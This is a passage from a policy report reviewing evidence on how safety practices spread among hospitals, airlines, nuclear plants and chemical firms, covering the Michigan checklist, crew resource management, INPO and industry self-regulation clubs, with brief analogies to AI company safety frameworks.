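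The most suggestive result concerned a scoring system for the severity of pneumonia. Its use rose from 2 to 42 per cent of patients in the participating hospitals and from 2 to 21 per cent in the others. Comparing the participating hospitals only before and after the programme would suggest a gain of 40 percentage points, but subtracting the gain in the other hospitals leaves 20. That figure is uncertain because each percentage is based on only 50 to 60 patients. The estimate is compatible with effects ranging from more than halving the odds that staff would use the score to raising them elevenfold.

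The mortality results show the risk of picking out favourable findings. Among the medical patients whose notes the reviewers read, mortality fell from 10.3 to 6.1 per cent in participating hospitals and rose from 17.3 to 21.4 per cent in the others, a statistically significant difference. But the reviewers judged fewer than 8 per cent of the deaths avoidable, and preventing every avoidable death in the participating hospitals would have lowered their rate only to about 9.5 per cent. Safer care therefore cannot explain most of the gap, which is probably due to differences between the patients in the two groups.

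The Health Foundation's *Safer Patients Initiative* (2011) reported that the evaluators found no significant added effect. Few sponsors of exemplar schemes have paid for a test this rigorous, and fewer would have published such a result. Benning and colleagues said they might have reached a different conclusion without comparison hospitals.

### The rising tide

A result like this could mean that the programme contributed nothing beyond what hospitals were already doing, or that its ideas worked but had already reached the comparison hospitals. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, called the underlying problem the "rising tide". Organisations tend to launch and evaluate a programme when concern about an issue is already high and pressure to address it is growing throughout the health system. The comparison sites are then improving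 too, which shrinks the difference an evaluator can observe.

A little algebra shows why the usual comparison cannot settle the question. Let T be the improvement that would have happened everywhere without the programme, E the programme's extra effect on participants, and S its spillover to the comparison hospitals. Then

participants' gain − comparison hospitals' gain = (T + E) − (T + S) = E − S.

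If the difference is zero, E and S may both be zero, in which case the programme was useless, or equally large, in which case it helped everyone.

Benning and colleagues thought that the improvements probably came from other national safety policies of the time, some with features similar to the programme's, and from growing agreement among doctors about good practice. These influences would have reached hospitals in both groups, so the exemplars would deserve little credit. The researchers also allowed that the programme's full effect might appear only later.

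Several kinds of evidence could help separate spillover from a general trend. Records from well before the programme would show whether the comparison hospitals were already improving at the same pace, which would point to a general trend. Spillover should be stronger in hospitals that shared staff or services with a participant. Evaluators could also look for features unique to the programme, such as the exact wording of its forms, since a hospital that uses the same form probably got it from a participant. They could also ask staff in the comparison hospitals how they had improved. In the first phase, the researchers interviewed and observed staff only in the four participating hospitals.

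Nine of the 18 comparison hospitals in the first phase were about to join the second, and some may have started preparing early. That would have made them look better than hospitals with no connection to the scheme.

### The checklist in Michigan

One of the best-known successes in hospital safety is the Michigan project, also known as Keystone, which targeted a largely preventable infection. Intensive care patients often need a central line, a thin tube that runs into a large vein near the heart, and bacteria that enter along it go straight into the blood. The project asked intensive care staff to follow five practices: clean their hands, disinfect the skin with chlorhexidine, cover the patient and themselves with full sterile barriers, prefer a vein under the collarbone, and remove lines that are no longer needed.

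*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) reports that the average infection rate across the 103 participating units fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 2.3 within three months and 1.4 after 18 months. The median unit's rate fell from 2.7 to zero. Rates stayed low for a further 18 months. The original report, *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections* (2006), estimated a reduction of up to 66 per cent, which is large but smaller than the raw averages imply.

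The original study had no comparison group, and the hospitals reported their own infections. Later research found that in-hospital mortality fell more in 95 Michigan hospitals than in 364 others in the surrounding region, although deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. A randomised trial elsewhere found that the programme reduced infections by more than the general downward trend. The project therefore probably reduced infections, and is a good test of whether other places can copy a safety practice that works.

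*Explaining Michigan* argues that the simple checklist credited in popular accounts was only part of a much larger social effort, and gives six reasons for the effort's success. Hospitals joined because others had joined and they did not want to be left out, which is the pressure to conform that DiMaggio and Powell described. Frequent meetings and calls created a community whose members expected good practice from each other. The project's leaders presented infections as a problem that clinicians could solve together, where many had accepted them as a routine consequence of intensive care. The project used several methods at once to change habits on the ward. It fed infection figures back to the units, so staff could see when they were falling short. Its leaders mostly relied on persuasion but were prepared to threaten sanctions against laggards.

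The same paper warns against copying only the visible parts of such a programme. It uses the physicist Richard Feynman's story of islanders who built imitation runways, hoping cargo planes would return. A hospital that hands out a checklist without the programme's meetings, data and leadership may be doing something similar.

The theory is persuasive, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that infections fell. Nobody did fieldwork while the project was running. The social scientists developed their explanation afterwards from interviews and discussions with the project's leaders, two of whom are co-authors. Programme leaders may well overrate the parts that took the most effort.

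### England tries to match it

The English government announced its own version in 2008, and the National Patient Safety Agency ran it from April 2009 to March 2011 under the name Matching Michigan. More than 200 intensive care units took part, nearly all of those in England. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, compare the two programmes, and the main differences are these:

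| | Michigan | Matching Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | A prestigious university and the state hospital association | A government agency, with senior clinicians |
| Joining | All units together | Four groups, one after another |
| Contact between units | Weekly calls at first, then workshops every six months | Two training events per group; calls ended after poor attendance |
| Recommended practices | New to the units as a checklist | Government policy since 2007 |
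| Infection figures | Leaders asked for reporting by staff outside the unit | Each unit chose its own method |
| Average infections per 1,000 catheter days | From 7.7 to 1.4 | From 3.7 to 1.48 |

Infection rates in England fell by 60 per cent and ended almost the same as Michigan's (last row). But because the English units joined in groups, evaluators could track those still waiting. If the programme had caused the fall, each new group should have started near the original rate of 3.7. Instead, each started at about the rate the previous group had reached after its training. Infections that patients had acquired outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at the same pace as those acquired inside.

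That second comparison helps with the problem in the algebra. The waiting units knew about the programme and could read its advice, so their improvement might have been spillover. But a programme for intensive care units seems less likely to have had an equal effect on patients outside them. The simplest explanation is a general improvement in infection control, a large T. Hospitals in England had been under pressure to control infections for years, with compulsory reporting of some infections, new powers of inspection and, from 2009, money at stake for some hospitals. Matching Michigan may have added to that pressure, but its own contribution is hard to separate from the rest.

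Researchers spent about 910 hours in 19 units, 17 of which were taking part in the programme. One participating unit had changed radically because of it. Staff in five others said that it had reinforced improvements already under way. In the remaining 11, staff gave it little credit for anything except a new system for counting infections. One co-author was the programme's senior clinical lead, though the findings are not very favourable to it.

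Staff at the unit that changed had thought they had no particular problem until they saw their own figures. A young consultant (a senior specialist in the NHS) then built an alliance of doctors and nurses. He had a senior nurse watch each insertion with the checklist in hand and interrupt anyone who broke sterile technique. The rule also applied to consultants, partly so that junior doctors would see it enforced. The unit's infection rate fell to zero.

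The same tools did little in many other places. Only eight of the 17 units understood that staff should use the checklist during the procedure, and only two consistently used it as intended. Others treated it as a form to complete afterwards. Some units with high measured infection rates blamed the data, and some with low ones saw no need to change, even where their counting was too poor to support that conclusion. Many staff thought they had already solved the problem, and in one unit somebody crossed out the title on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

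Those staff had a point. In any given month, almost two-thirds of units reported no infections, and the researchers saw good hygiene nearly everywhere, including in the two units outside the programme. Many units had reached good practice by other routes, which left a new programme little to improve. The researchers criticise the units that still had weak habits and a rigid hierarchy and did not use the chance to change. They acknowledge that their visits were brief and that they did not audit practice systematically.

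### What documents carry and what people carry

Written guidance spread knowledge of the five practices well. When Matching Michigan began, the practices had been official guidance in English hospitals for two years, and staff on every ward the researchers visited knew them. This suggests that a document can spread a technical rule when the rule is short, the evidence for it is strong and a regulator is pressing for it. A blueprint that lists equipment and settings can probably do the same for a hospital that runs the same software. The frameworks that AI companies publish are also easy to copy in this sense, since a rival need only read them.

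A document can do much less to give someone the authority to enforce the rule. One junior doctor described inserting lines with only a pair of gloves because a consultant insisted and would otherwise have made the rest of the day miserable. The doctor already knew the rule, but the ward lacked a senior colleague who would let a nurse stop the procedure. Where senior doctors backed them, nurses could order junior doctors to put on gowns and masks. A document cannot provide such a colleague, though a visit to a hospital where nurses do stop consultants may persuade a doubtful consultant that it is possible.

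Units acted on bad infection rates only when their own staff believed the count. This is a reason to pay someone to collect the data properly before a programme asks units to change. England kept working on data collection after Matching Michigan. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a group of specialists set up a programme in 2011 to create a standard national system for monitoring these infections, partly because units had varied so much in how they detected and reported them.

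Personal contact is not enough by itself. The Safer Patients Initiative had learning sessions, site visits and conference calls, but produced no clear gain over the comparison hospitals. Its contacts were mostly among managers and selected staff, while the work that had to change was on the wards. An exemplar scheme therefore needs to consider which staff meet each other. A ward nurse may pass on more in a day with another ward nurse than two chief executives can in a month of calls, although none of these studies tested that directly. Dixon-Woods and Martin (2016), in *Does quality improvement improve quality*, describe the evidence for hospital improvement methods in general as very mixed, partly because hospitals often do not apply the methods faithfully.

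Direct contact between hospitals also spreads methods slowly. England's 23 digital exemplars worked with 25 followers over about three years, or roughly one each, while a document can reach every hospital in a day. Methods would spread faster if each follower then taught other hospitals. If all 48 hospitals had each taken on one more over the next three years, the total would have reached 96, and 192 three years after that. This would need steady funding for staff time, but funding for the exemplar programme ended just as the followers had become able to teach.

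## How airlines and nuclear plants spread safety practices

American airlines and nuclear power companies have passed safety practices to one another for more than four decades, far longer than the NHS's exemplar programme for hospitals lasted. Several routines that began at one or two firms are now normal across the industry. In aviation they include training crews to speak up, collecting near-miss reports and flight data, and running a formal system for managing safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses airlines, eventually made much of this compulsory, but usually after many airlines were already doing it.

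### Training crews to speak up

In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its crew dealt with a landing-gear problem. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) partly blamed the captain, who did not take in what his juniors told him, and the flight engineer, who was not assertive enough. At a NASA workshop the following year, researchers traced the human errors behind most crashes to failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. Many of the airline representatives left determined to train their crews differently.

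In 1981, United Airlines began the first comprehensive American programme in what is now called crew resource management. The method teaches junior officers to question an order they think is wrong, and captains to share out tasks and listen. *CRM Concepts in Flight Training and Checking* (1989) describes the programme's goal as showing pilots that some ways of working in a cockpit are more effective than others.

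The first courses had obvious faults. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (1999), explain that United adapted its course from one for business managers. Other airlines also borrowed from management training, and some had pilots play games such as choosing supplies for survival on the Moon. Most pilots accepted the training, but some called it "charm school". Later courses, such as Delta's, dealt with actual flying. By 1986 a growing number of airlines in the United States and abroad had programmes. Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) noted that the training had spread widely in civil and military aviation while people were still asking whether it worked.

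Helmreich and colleagues pointed out that accident rates over a limited period will never give strong evidence on that question, because crashes are too rare and training courses too varied. They relied instead on observers who watched crews on ordinary flights, when the pilots' jobs were not at stake. Training changed behaviour where it included simulator practice and regular refreshers. But the improvement in attitudes partly wore off within a few years, even with refreshers, and a few pilots at every airline rejected the training altogether.

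Courses that an airline bought from another airline or a training company were less effective than courses it designed around its own culture and operations. American courses did much worse abroad, especially in countries where junior officers were reluctant to question a captain.

From 1990, the FAA encouraged crew resource management training by letting airlines design their own pilot training if they built crew resource management into all of it. Eight of the ten largest airlines joined this voluntary program. The FAA then made the training compulsory for all airline pilots from March 1998, and for flight attendants and dispatchers a year later. GAO's *Human Factors* (1997) found that the voluntary program specified the training much better than the mandate did. Under the voluntary program, a pilot who changes altitude has to announce the new figure and point at the indicator until the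 other pilot points and repeats it. An inspector can check whether they do this. For the mandatory training, the FAA offered a list of suggested topics but no standard for judging a course, and one inspector approved a course because he believed the airline "would probably establish a good program".

The mandate therefore made every airline run a course but did little to ensure that the courses were good. The FAA replied that nobody had yet developed a valid way to measure this kind of performance. GAO found that pilots' performance contributed to about 30 per cent of the 169 accidents at the largest airlines between 1983 and 1995, and that in about a third of those cases the crew had failed to apply the principles. In July 1994, 13 years after United's first course, a USAir captain who had become disoriented in a storm at Charlotte, North Carolina, ordered his first officer to push the nose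 down. The first officer did not question the order, and 37 people died in the crash.

### Near-miss reports and flight data

Pilots know about many mistakes that nobody else sees. To learn about them, the FAA and the pilots' union encouraged crews to report when they had strayed from their assigned altitude, at USAir from 1990 to 1992 and at Alaska Airlines for six months from August 1994. American Airlines began a wider programme in June 1994 that covered every kind of safety problem. In 1997 the FAA opened this kind of programme to other airlines through a two-year demonstration. In these programmes, a committee from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews each report and decides what to fix.

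Aircraft also record what happens on routine flights. An airline can run these recordings through software that flags problems such as descending too fast. British Airways started doing this in 1962. By 1997, about 33 foreign airlines had such programmes but only four American ones did, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1997). American airlines had good evidence that the method was workable, but many still had not copied it.

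The FAA set up a three-year, $5.5 million demonstration in July 1995 to get them started. It bought recorders for 15 Boeing 737s at each of three airlines: United, US Airways and Continental. The FAA chose these airlines partly for their financial stability and management commitment, and required each to reach an agreement with its pilots' union, so they were probably more willing and able than most airlines. Eight other airlines attended meetings to learn from the three, and the FAA's contractor was to write guidelines based on their experience.

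American and foreign airlines had already found problems this way. One airline discovered that its aircraft descended too fast unusually often on the approach to one runway. Air traffic control had set the approach too high, and the FAA changed it after the airline shared its findings. The change presumably helped every airline that used the runway, including those without recorders.

The demonstration also produced figures for the adoption rule. For an airline that equips 50 aircraft, the FAA's contractor estimated the following yearly amounts:

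| Term in the adoption rule | Estimate |
|---|---|
| v (savings on fuel and engine maintenance) | $1,486,000 |
| d·l (savings from fewer accidents) | $165,000 |
| c (equipment and staff) | $759,000 |

The estimated savings on fuel and engines are almost twice the programme's cost, while the estimated savings on accident costs are only about a fifth of it. GAO could not verify these preliminary estimates, and the accident figure assumed a hypothetical 1 per cent fall in accident costs. Even with a 4 per cent fall, the safety savings alone would not have covered the programme's cost. An airline that equipped only 15 aircraft would roughly break even, because it would still need most of the staff.

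GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2010) found that 21 of the 25 large carriers had active flight-data programmes, but only 11 of the 65 smaller ones did. Smaller carriers said recorders cost about $12,000 for a new aircraft and up to $35,000 to add to an old one. Reporting programmes need little equipment, and 73 airlines had them.

Airlines promised safety programmes faster than they set them up. After a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, killing 50 people, the FAA asked airlines to commit to specific safety practices. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that 93 per cent of US carriers had sent written promises, which included setting up programmes for confidential hazard reporting and flight-data analysis. In 2010 Congress told the FAA to consider including both in a compulsory safety system (FAA, *Safety Management Systems for Part 121 Certificate Holders*, 2010). The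 final rule required every airline to let employees report hazards confidentially, but it did not require flight-data analysis.

### The protection that made sharing possible

American airlines had been slow to analyse flight data largely because they and their pilots feared how others would use it. In the early 1990s, a Flight Safety Foundation study described flight-data programmes (FOQA in America) as one of the most powerful safety tools available and data protection as a critical issue, according to the foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004).

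Airlines and pilots feared that the data would be used to punish them. In 1995 the FAA promised in a letter not to use data from these programmes to take action against an airline or its employees. In agreements with their unions, airlines similarly promised not to discipline pilots, and the agreements usually required the airline to remove identifying details within seven days. Airlines and pilots also feared publicity, since anyone can request federal records. In 1996 Congress barred the FAA from releasing safety information that companies had volunteered if release would discourage them from volunteering more and withholding it was consistent with the agency's safety duties.

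The third fear was lawsuits, and protection against them remained partial. After the Charlotte crash, a federal court made USAir give internal safety documents to the plaintiffs, but barred them from using the documents outside the lawsuit. The judge thought airlines would continue to audit themselves anyway because they had a strong interest in safety. After an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, another court protected reports that pilots had filed under the airline's programme, unless the plaintiffs could show real need. The court saw a genuine risk that pilots would otherwise stop reporting.

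Pilots who promptly report a violation are protected from punishment, while those who stay silent can still be punished if someone finds out. GAO explains that the protection applies if the violation was unintentional, involved no crime, drugs or alcohol, caused no accident, and had not already come to the FAA's attention. FAA officials believed that reporting programmes brought in information they would otherwise have missed 95 per cent of the time.

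Between 2006 and 2008, four large airlines and their unions suspended their reporting programmes, partly because pilots feared discipline. At one airline, pilots complained that reports had led directly to letters of reprimand or unpaid time off. All four programmes had restarted or were restarting by June 2009. The suspensions support the second court's view that reporting is fragile, although these pilots feared their employers more than lawsuits.

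Secrecy also has drawbacks. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, opposed stronger protection for airlines' safety data because this could make gathering evidence harder for people suing an airline. Passengers cannot use the data to choose a safer airline either. But the protection covers only the report of an event, so the FAA can still punish a violation it can prove from other evidence.

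### What pooling data can and cannot reveal

Sharing data lets evaluators detect changes in rare events sooner. The formula that gave 4,700 site-years for a yearly risk of 1 per cent also works for flights. To detect a halving in the rate of an event that happens once in 10,000 flights, evaluators need about 470,000 flights before the change and the same number after it. An airline with 100,000 flights a year would need nearly five years on each side. Twenty such airlines that pooled their data would need about 12 weeks on each side.

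By 2010, 28 airlines were contributing reports to a shared FAA system, and 13 of them also contributed flight data. An outside contractor pooled the information so that airlines could compare themselves with national trends. A joint team from the FAA and the industry had also been studying past accidents and choosing remedies since 1998. The goal set in 1998 was to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80 per cent by 2007 (GAO, 2000). The team says its work helped the industry exceed that goal, but aircraft and warning equipment also improved over the same period, and there was no comparison group.

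Pooling data helps more with measuring how often events happen than with understanding why. Aircraft recorders capture every fast descent, so their data can be used to calculate a rate. Reports can explain why an event happened, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many events go unreported. Both sources can also miss a danger entirely. The NTSB told GAO that in numerous serious incidents and accidents it had investigated, the flight data had shown no sign of the underlying problem.

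### Safety management systems

A safety management system is a set of routines for finding hazards, judging how serious they are, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, decided in 2006 that countries should require every airline to have one. The NTSB's *Safety Management Systems Presentation* dates the FAA's first guidance for airlines to June of that year. In 2007 the FAA began a voluntary pilot project, and in August 2010, after the Buffalo crash, Congress ordered the agency to make the systems compulsory.

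GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2014) reported that 77 of the 83 American airlines were putting safety management systems in place before any rule required it. The FAA graded their progress on four levels, and 58 of the 77 were on the first two. At level one, top managers have promised the resources and compared what the airline does with what it should be doing. A system is not fully working until level three, which only 19 airlines had reached. The airlines had also known for more than three years that a rule was coming, so their adoption may not have been entirely voluntary.

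The pilot project did show how to run a safety management system (SMS) at airlines of very different sizes. Large carriers mostly built theirs into existing divisions and committees, while at a small carrier the director of safety might be the only support staff. The FAA also offered free software, which 55 airlines in the project used. According to the FAA's *SMS for 121 Operators*, the agency drew on lessons from the project when it wrote the final rule.

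The project did not show that safety management systems prevent accidents. FAA analysts estimated the benefit by identifying 123 accidents in the ten years to 2010 whose causes such a system could have mitigated. The FAA's final rule, *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), put the benefits over ten years at between $105 million and $242 million in present value, and the costs at $135 million, not counting the cost of fixing the hazards that airlines would find. At the low end of that range, the costs exceed the benefits. A demonstration alone would not have persuaded a cautious airline, or perhaps a cautious regulator, and the FAA issued the rule because Congress required it.

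The rule gave airlines six months to submit a plan and three years to carry it out. Each airline had to name one executive accountable for safety. Airlines that had already started voluntarily were not exempt, so they had to find and fill any gaps in their systems. The rule's main effect was probably to move the many airlines on levels one and two to a working system, and to bring in the few that had not started. Some AI laws now similarly make voluntary frameworks mandatory.

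In 2024, the FAA's rule *Safety Management Systems* extended the requirement to have such a system to commuter airlines, charter operators and air tour companies. The U.S. Department of Transportation's summary of the rule also lists certain aircraft manufacturers.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The nuclear industry went further and created a permanent body to inspect its own members. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident ruined the reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered changes at plants across the country. A presidential commission investigated the accident and urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a commercial reactor joined.

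Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the main study of how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works. Roughly every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities visits each plant. The team spends about two weeks watching people work and comparing what it sees with the institute's standards. The plant gets a rating from 1 (best) to 5. The institute does not publish the ratings, but it reveals them at a yearly meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly rated plant has to sit among colleagues whose own businesses could be ruined by an accident at that plant.

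Financial pressure reinforces the embarrassment. The utilities' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to the institute and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. Since 1975, the law that caps nuclear damages has also required every reactor operator to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's insurance covers. The contribution was limited to $5 million per reactor at first, and Congress raised the limit to $63 million in 1988.

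The institute's hardest case was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant whose management it criticised for years. Its ratings and peer pressure had little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then wrote the company a scathing letter about its management, and its top executives soon left. Rees argues that the institute's influence depends on the regulator in the background.

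Training practices also became mandatory after most plants had adopted them. The institute began accrediting plants' training programmes, and in 1985 the NRC decided to rely on that accreditation and issued a policy statement instead of a rule. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had called for binding requirements, and the NRC issued a training rule in 1993.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from roughly seven a year per reactor in 1980 to around one by the mid-1990s. But every utility joined the institute at once, so there is no comparison group, and in the same years the NRC tightened its rules and operators gained experience. Rees uses documents and interviews with people in the industry to explain how the pressure works, but this evidence cannot show how much of the improvement the institute caused.

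Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) examined whether safety changed when utilities sold reactors to companies that kept the profits from running them. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and some measures improved. One likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut, so its owner gains by avoiding the faults that shut it down. Many nuclear safety practices therefore have a substantial v in the adoption rule. The study cannot measure the institute's contribution, because the old and new owners were all members.

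### Why one firm's accident worries its rivals

In 2015, the trade association's chief executive told reporters that airlines compete fiercely on everything except safety (AIN, *FAA Releases Final Rule Requiring Airline Safety Systems*, 2015). This may be partly public relations, but airlines do have a reason to cooperate on safety, because a crash frightens passengers away from other airlines too. Nuclear operators have a similar reason, since a meltdown brings new rules for every reactor.

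Shared fate has a more limited effect than it first seems, because it does not raise l, the loss a firm would bear from its own accident. It gives the firm a reason to care about other firms' safety. Take the routine from the earlier example, which costs $1 million a year and saves the firm $0.5 million, and suppose that there are 50 such firms. An accident at any one of them costs each of the others $20 million. If the other 49 all adopt the routine, each halving a 1 per cent risk, a firm saves

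49 × 0.005 × $20 million = $4.9 million a year.

An agreement under which every firm adopts the routine is therefore worth $5.4 million a year to each firm and costs it $1 million. But any one firm would gain $0.5 million a year by quietly dropping the routine while the rest kept it. This explains why rivals would pay for a body like INPO, and why that body needs inspections to find firms that have dropped the routine and penalties to remove the incentive to do so.

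The calculation also shows why the number of firms matters. Fifty chief executives can meet in one room, and their firms can be inspected every two years. With 5,000 firms, each would gain about as much from general adoption as it would with fifty only if an accident cost it a hundredth as much, and its own contribution would be barely noticeable.

### Which conditions did the work

Safety practices may spread more easily among airlines and nuclear plants because there are few firms, accidents are visible, a regulator can take away a firm's licence, and one firm's failure hurts the whole industry. These conditions are not sufficient. Before 1979 the nuclear industry already had few companies, a licensing regulator and a law that made operators share the cost of a disaster, but it did not set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) until after the Three Mile Island accident. The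 accident showed utilities that the shared loss was real and that the government might step in if they did nothing.

The pilots of safety management systems offer a better test, because the FAA tried the same method on four parts of the aviation industry. GAO's figures for spring 2014 show very different results:

| Part of the industry | Number of firms or sites | Known to be putting a system in place | State of the rule |
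|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 83 | 77 | Congress had ordered it; due that year |
| Airports | 545 | 9 | Proposed in 2010, then delayed |
| Designers and manufacturers | About 3,000 | About 6 | A committee was studying it |
| Repair stations | More than 4,700 | 15 | None planned |

Repair stations are the clearest case of safety practices failing to spread. They maintain the aircraft that airlines fly, the FAA licenses both, and a bad repair can cause a crash. Yet fewer than one in 300 repair stations had joined the pilot project. Even that figure overstates participation, because four of the five participants GAO interviewed had stopped or had never really begun. One said the FAA had not answered its questions or commented on its plans.

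Airlines and repair stations differ in several ways, so the table cannot isolate one cause. Repair stations are far more numerous, and the public blames the airline first for a crash. Evidence from airports narrows the possible causes a little. Airports are well known and hold FAA licences, and 31 of them took part in pilot studies, many with federal grants. But when the rule stalled, only nine were known to be going ahead. Officials and companies suspected that firms were waiting for a rule or clearer guidance. This suggests that much of the airlines' enthusiasm came from knowing that a rule was coming.

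Safety practices can also spread when no rule is expected. Crew resource management spread for more than a decade before the FAA required it, helped by crash investigators who repeatedly and publicly identified the same failing. Flight-data analysis spread among large airlines without a mandate because it saved fuel and because pilots and airlines had some protection from punishment. Both practices benefited firms or their staff, while safety management systems offered repair shops few such benefits.

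Airlines might still put pressure on repair stations through their contracts, even though the 2024 rule left the stations out. A senior FAA official expected airlines to look harder at the shops they hire once their own systems had to cover risks from contractors. Customer pressure also spread green certification to suppliers in China.

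## What praise, industry clubs and public shaming do to other firms

Most firms, including nearly all US aircraft repair stations, never join a pilot project or win recognition as exemplars. An exemplar scheme changes these firms only if another firm's reward or embarrassment gives them a reason to act. Some industries have tried to create that reason by forming clubs whose members promise good conduct, and regulators have tried both praise and public criticism.

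### A club without penalties

The American chemical industry formed such a club in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox describe the public mood behind it in their 2000 paper, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Polls also showed that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies.

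Firms that share a reputation have an incentive to free ride on each other's safety work. Suppose a safety programme costing one company $1 million a year would improve the industry's reputation enough to earn its firms another $10 million in total. A company with a fifth of the industry's business would gain $2 million and might pay for the programme alone, but one with a thousandth would gain $10,000 and prefer to let others pay. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that firms can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining. She found that associations had imposed such codes only in industries that the public distrusted.

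The Chemical Manufacturers Association made the Responsible Care programme a condition of membership for its roughly 180 companies. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as process safety, emergency response and pollution, but each company set its own targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the duty to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled anyone for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

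To find out whether members cleaned up faster anyway, King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were in the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants must report their emissions. King and Lenox gave more weight to chemicals for which the law treats smaller spills as emergencies. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated the normal emissions for a plant of each size and line of business, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

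Large, well-known firms and those that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to be members, as the free-riding argument predicts, but so were firms that polluted more than their peers. Members then improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record, a test that relies only on firms that joined or left during the study. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported more carefully. The safer conclusion is therefore that members improved no faster than non-members, rather than that they improved more slowly.

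This does not quite prove that the programme was useless, because a comparison with non-members would miss any benefit that reached them too, as with the English hospitals. The chemical industry as a whole improved faster after 1990 and cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, while members carried on at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the firms outside it. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox later attributed the industry's progress to public pressure and more efficient production. King and Lenox's study covers only pollution, not accidents.

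Poor performers had good reasons to join. Outsiders could not easily distinguish a member that worked hard on the codes from one that only filed its self-assessment. If something went wrong, either could cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. This protection is most useful to the firms most likely to need it, so a club that cannot observe or punish its members tends to attract them. King and Lenox add that an association that exists to protect a reputation can also try to change public perceptions without reducing pollution.

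### What outside checks add

A club like this gives firms the reward, s in the adoption rule, for joining rather than for adopting anything. The routine in the earlier example costs a firm $1 million a year and saves it $0.5 million. If membership brings $0.6 million a year in goodwill whether or not the firm runs the routine, the firm will join and skip the routine.

Now suppose that an auditor visits every third year and always finds and expels members that lack the routine. If an expelled firm can rejoin after a year, it loses $0.6 million every three years, or an average of $0.2 million a year, which is still too little to make the routine pay. If expulsion lasts three years, the firm loses $1.8 million each time, or an average of $0.6 million a year, and it adopts the routine. A club that cannot afford frequent audits can therefore expel members for longer instead, provided that its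 badge is worth something.

ISO 14001 is an international standard for companies' environmental management systems, and a company that wants the certificate must let an independent auditor examine its system. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash have found that certified plants in the United States cut their pollution by more than uncertified ones. That is a better result than Responsible Care's, and the audits are a plausible reason. But companies that choose to seek certification may already intend to clean up. Auditors also examine the management system, and the standard sets no limit on emissions. Some other researchers doubt that certification makes much difference.

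The nuclear industry's peer ratings had more force because a regulator could act on them. According to King and Lenox, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They conclude that industry clubs may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who could be regulators, independent certifiers, campaign groups or journalists. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective clubs face an outside threat and have a clear, impartial way to judge compliance.

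By October 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Basta, writing in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, called the programme's evolution "remarkable" for its compulsory compliance and auditing. King and Lenox's data stop in 1996, so they cannot show whether these changes made members improve faster.

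### Performance Track

In 2000 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began praising plants through its National Environmental Performance Track, which it modelled on OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs. To qualify, a plant needed a clean legal record, a system for managing its environmental effects, promises that went beyond the law, and contact with its local community. Members received publicity, access to officials and a low priority for routine inspections, and were excused from some paperwork. The EPA estimated that the lighter rules would save the average member about $1,350 a year.

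Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, found no evidence for the EPA's claim that members of its Performance Track program were the country's top environmental performers. Applicants filled in a 29-page form, and the agency made its decisions without visiting them. It admitted 783 of 1,044 applicants. It never compared the plants it admitted with similar plants that had not applied, so it could not know whether its members were leaders.

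In a rough comparison by the EPA's inspector general, 22 of 27 members released less toxic material than their sector's average, but 13 of 35 had more compliance problems than average. Only two of 30 had kept all their promises. The EPA replied that many of the promises were deliberately ambitious and that members had met more than half of them. This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't make the members models for other firms.

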